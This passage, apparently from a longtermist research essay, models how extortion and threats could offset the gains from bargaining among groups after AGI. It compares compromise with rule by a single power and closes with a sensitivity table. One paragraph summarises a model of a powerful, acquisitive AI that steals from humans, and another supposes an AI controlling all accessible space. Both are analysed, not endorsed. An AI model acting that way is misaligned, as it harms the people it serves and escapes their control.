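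If the extorters' projects are neutral by Bob's values, extortion alone can leave him at most one percentage point worse off than he would have been without bargaining. But it also leaves him with smaller gains to offset the losses from any threats that people carry out. If he gives up half of his 10% and k is 100, the break-even threat share falls from about 0.09% to 0.04%.

Scrupulous groups are likely to lose the most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that technologies for blackmail would disproportionately benefit reckless and callous groups. Unlike a callous group, a group that represents and values many human lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. Repeated extortion would also widen the gap between the groups. If extorters took 1% of a group's remaining resources in each round, the group would have 37% left after 100 rounds, and the extorters could spend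 some of what they took on more threats.

Extortion is especially troubling if Christiano is right that altruists would create most of the value with only 1% of the resources. Extorters who took that 1% would remove most of the value by altruistic standards, even though almost all of space would keep the same owners. In Crawford's model, successful extortion would also raise the fanatics' growth rate and lower the altruists'.

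The losses would be smaller if extorters spent their gains on things the victims partly valued. For instance, if Bob considered Alice's projects a tenth as valuable as his own, he would lose only 90% of the value of whatever he paid.

### Would a single power do better?

If one government or AI controlled all accessible space, there would be no rival groups to threaten one another. But minorities would lose the bargaining power that lets them get what they value. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues that a dictator probably wouldn't have the best moral views, and that nobody else would be left to trade with.

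If a view has a 1% chance of being the ruler's, and anything other rulers would build is worthless on that view, then a single power has an expected value of about 0.01 on that view, the same as the starting value in the table. But a ruler could also build things that are much worse than worthless. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, a permanent dictator's future could fall anywhere between the best possible and the worst possible. If k were 100, a 0.01% chance that the ruler filled space with what is worst on that view would be enough to cancel the 0.01.

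A reader of MacAskill's post replies that a wise enough ruler could set up new ways to make moral progress with the help of AI. Divided power seems to have helped moral progress in the past, but the reader doubts that this will last, because AI persuasion could replace the human debates that made progress possible. This is a reason to think g could be lower than expected in a world with many powers, but it doesn't show that the ruler most likely to win would be wise.

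Economic arguments are also mixed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a powerful and acquisitive AI that can either trade with humans or steal from them. If several such AIs exist and humans can move between them, each has a reason to steal less so that its victims don't leave. But the earlier research it draws on suggests that strong parties treat weak ones better when they have a lasting stake in the whole society, and a single ruler might have such a stake. Competition would help Bob less if he controlled galaxies that he couldn't move, or if Alice threatened to harm victims she had created herself.

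A limited world government might be enough to stop threats. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but reduce the value of the future by 5% by making it less diverse and more authoritarian. On those figures, the government would do more harm than good, but it might be worth having if it also prevented threats. In a future that otherwise made the best use of its resources, a 5% loss would be justified if threats would have taken up more than 2.5% of resources when k is 1, or about 0.05% when k is 100. Forethought warns, however, that under majority rule the majority could ban what a minority values most.

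Groups could also bargain first and then create a single power. A comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence aligned with "the good," to avoid the dangers of taking rival systems into space. If the joint system carried out a fair bargain, it could deliver most of the gains from compromise and avoid later threats. But the countries could still threaten each other while negotiating its values, and any group left out would have little chance to change the result afterwards.

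*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* likewise says that a good compromise is easier to describe than to maintain. One suggestion is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will pass that preference on to their successors. The same approach might keep a ban on threats in place, but whoever designed the minds would have great power over everyone else.

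### The case for each answer

The case for compromise is strongest for a group that has a linear view and easily satisfied neighbors. Compromise could take that group from 1% of achievable value to 90%. With a k of 10, threats would have to consume 8% of all resources to cancel that gain, more than twice the share of world output that violence destroys today. Safeguards such as surrogate goals or a legal ban could keep the losses well below that, and some threats would have occurred even without compromise.

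Pessimists can point out that even a small chance of many executed threats may outweigh the gain from compromise. If there is a 1% chance that threats consume a tenth of all resources, someone with a k of 100 expects to lose about 10 points, which is more than the 9-point gain in the case based on Christiano. If linear preferences become common as people grow rich, most groups would gain very little by bargaining. If binding threats become common and victims refuse them as often as governments do now, even a few dozen modest threats could outweigh those gains.

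The table shows how changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result. In every row, threats use 0.2% of resources when the groups compromise, and the view starts from 1% of achievable value before any threats.

| Value with compromise, before threats | Badness ratio (k) | Threat share without compromise | Net effect of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | None | +0.87 |
| 90% | 100 | None | +0.69 |
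| 90% | 1,000 | None | −1.11 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.2% | +0.89 |
| 1.5% | 10 | None | −0.015 |
| 1.5% | 10 | 0.2% | +0.005 |

Optimists and pessimists could therefore agree that threats will use 0.2% of resources and still disagree about compromise. They might differ on whether other groups can be satisfied with few resources, how heavily to weigh the harms, or whether groups would have made the same threats without bargaining. The last question can matter most for people with a high k. When k is 1,000 and g is 90%, compromise has a net effect of −1.11 if it causes all the threats and +0.89 if it causes none.
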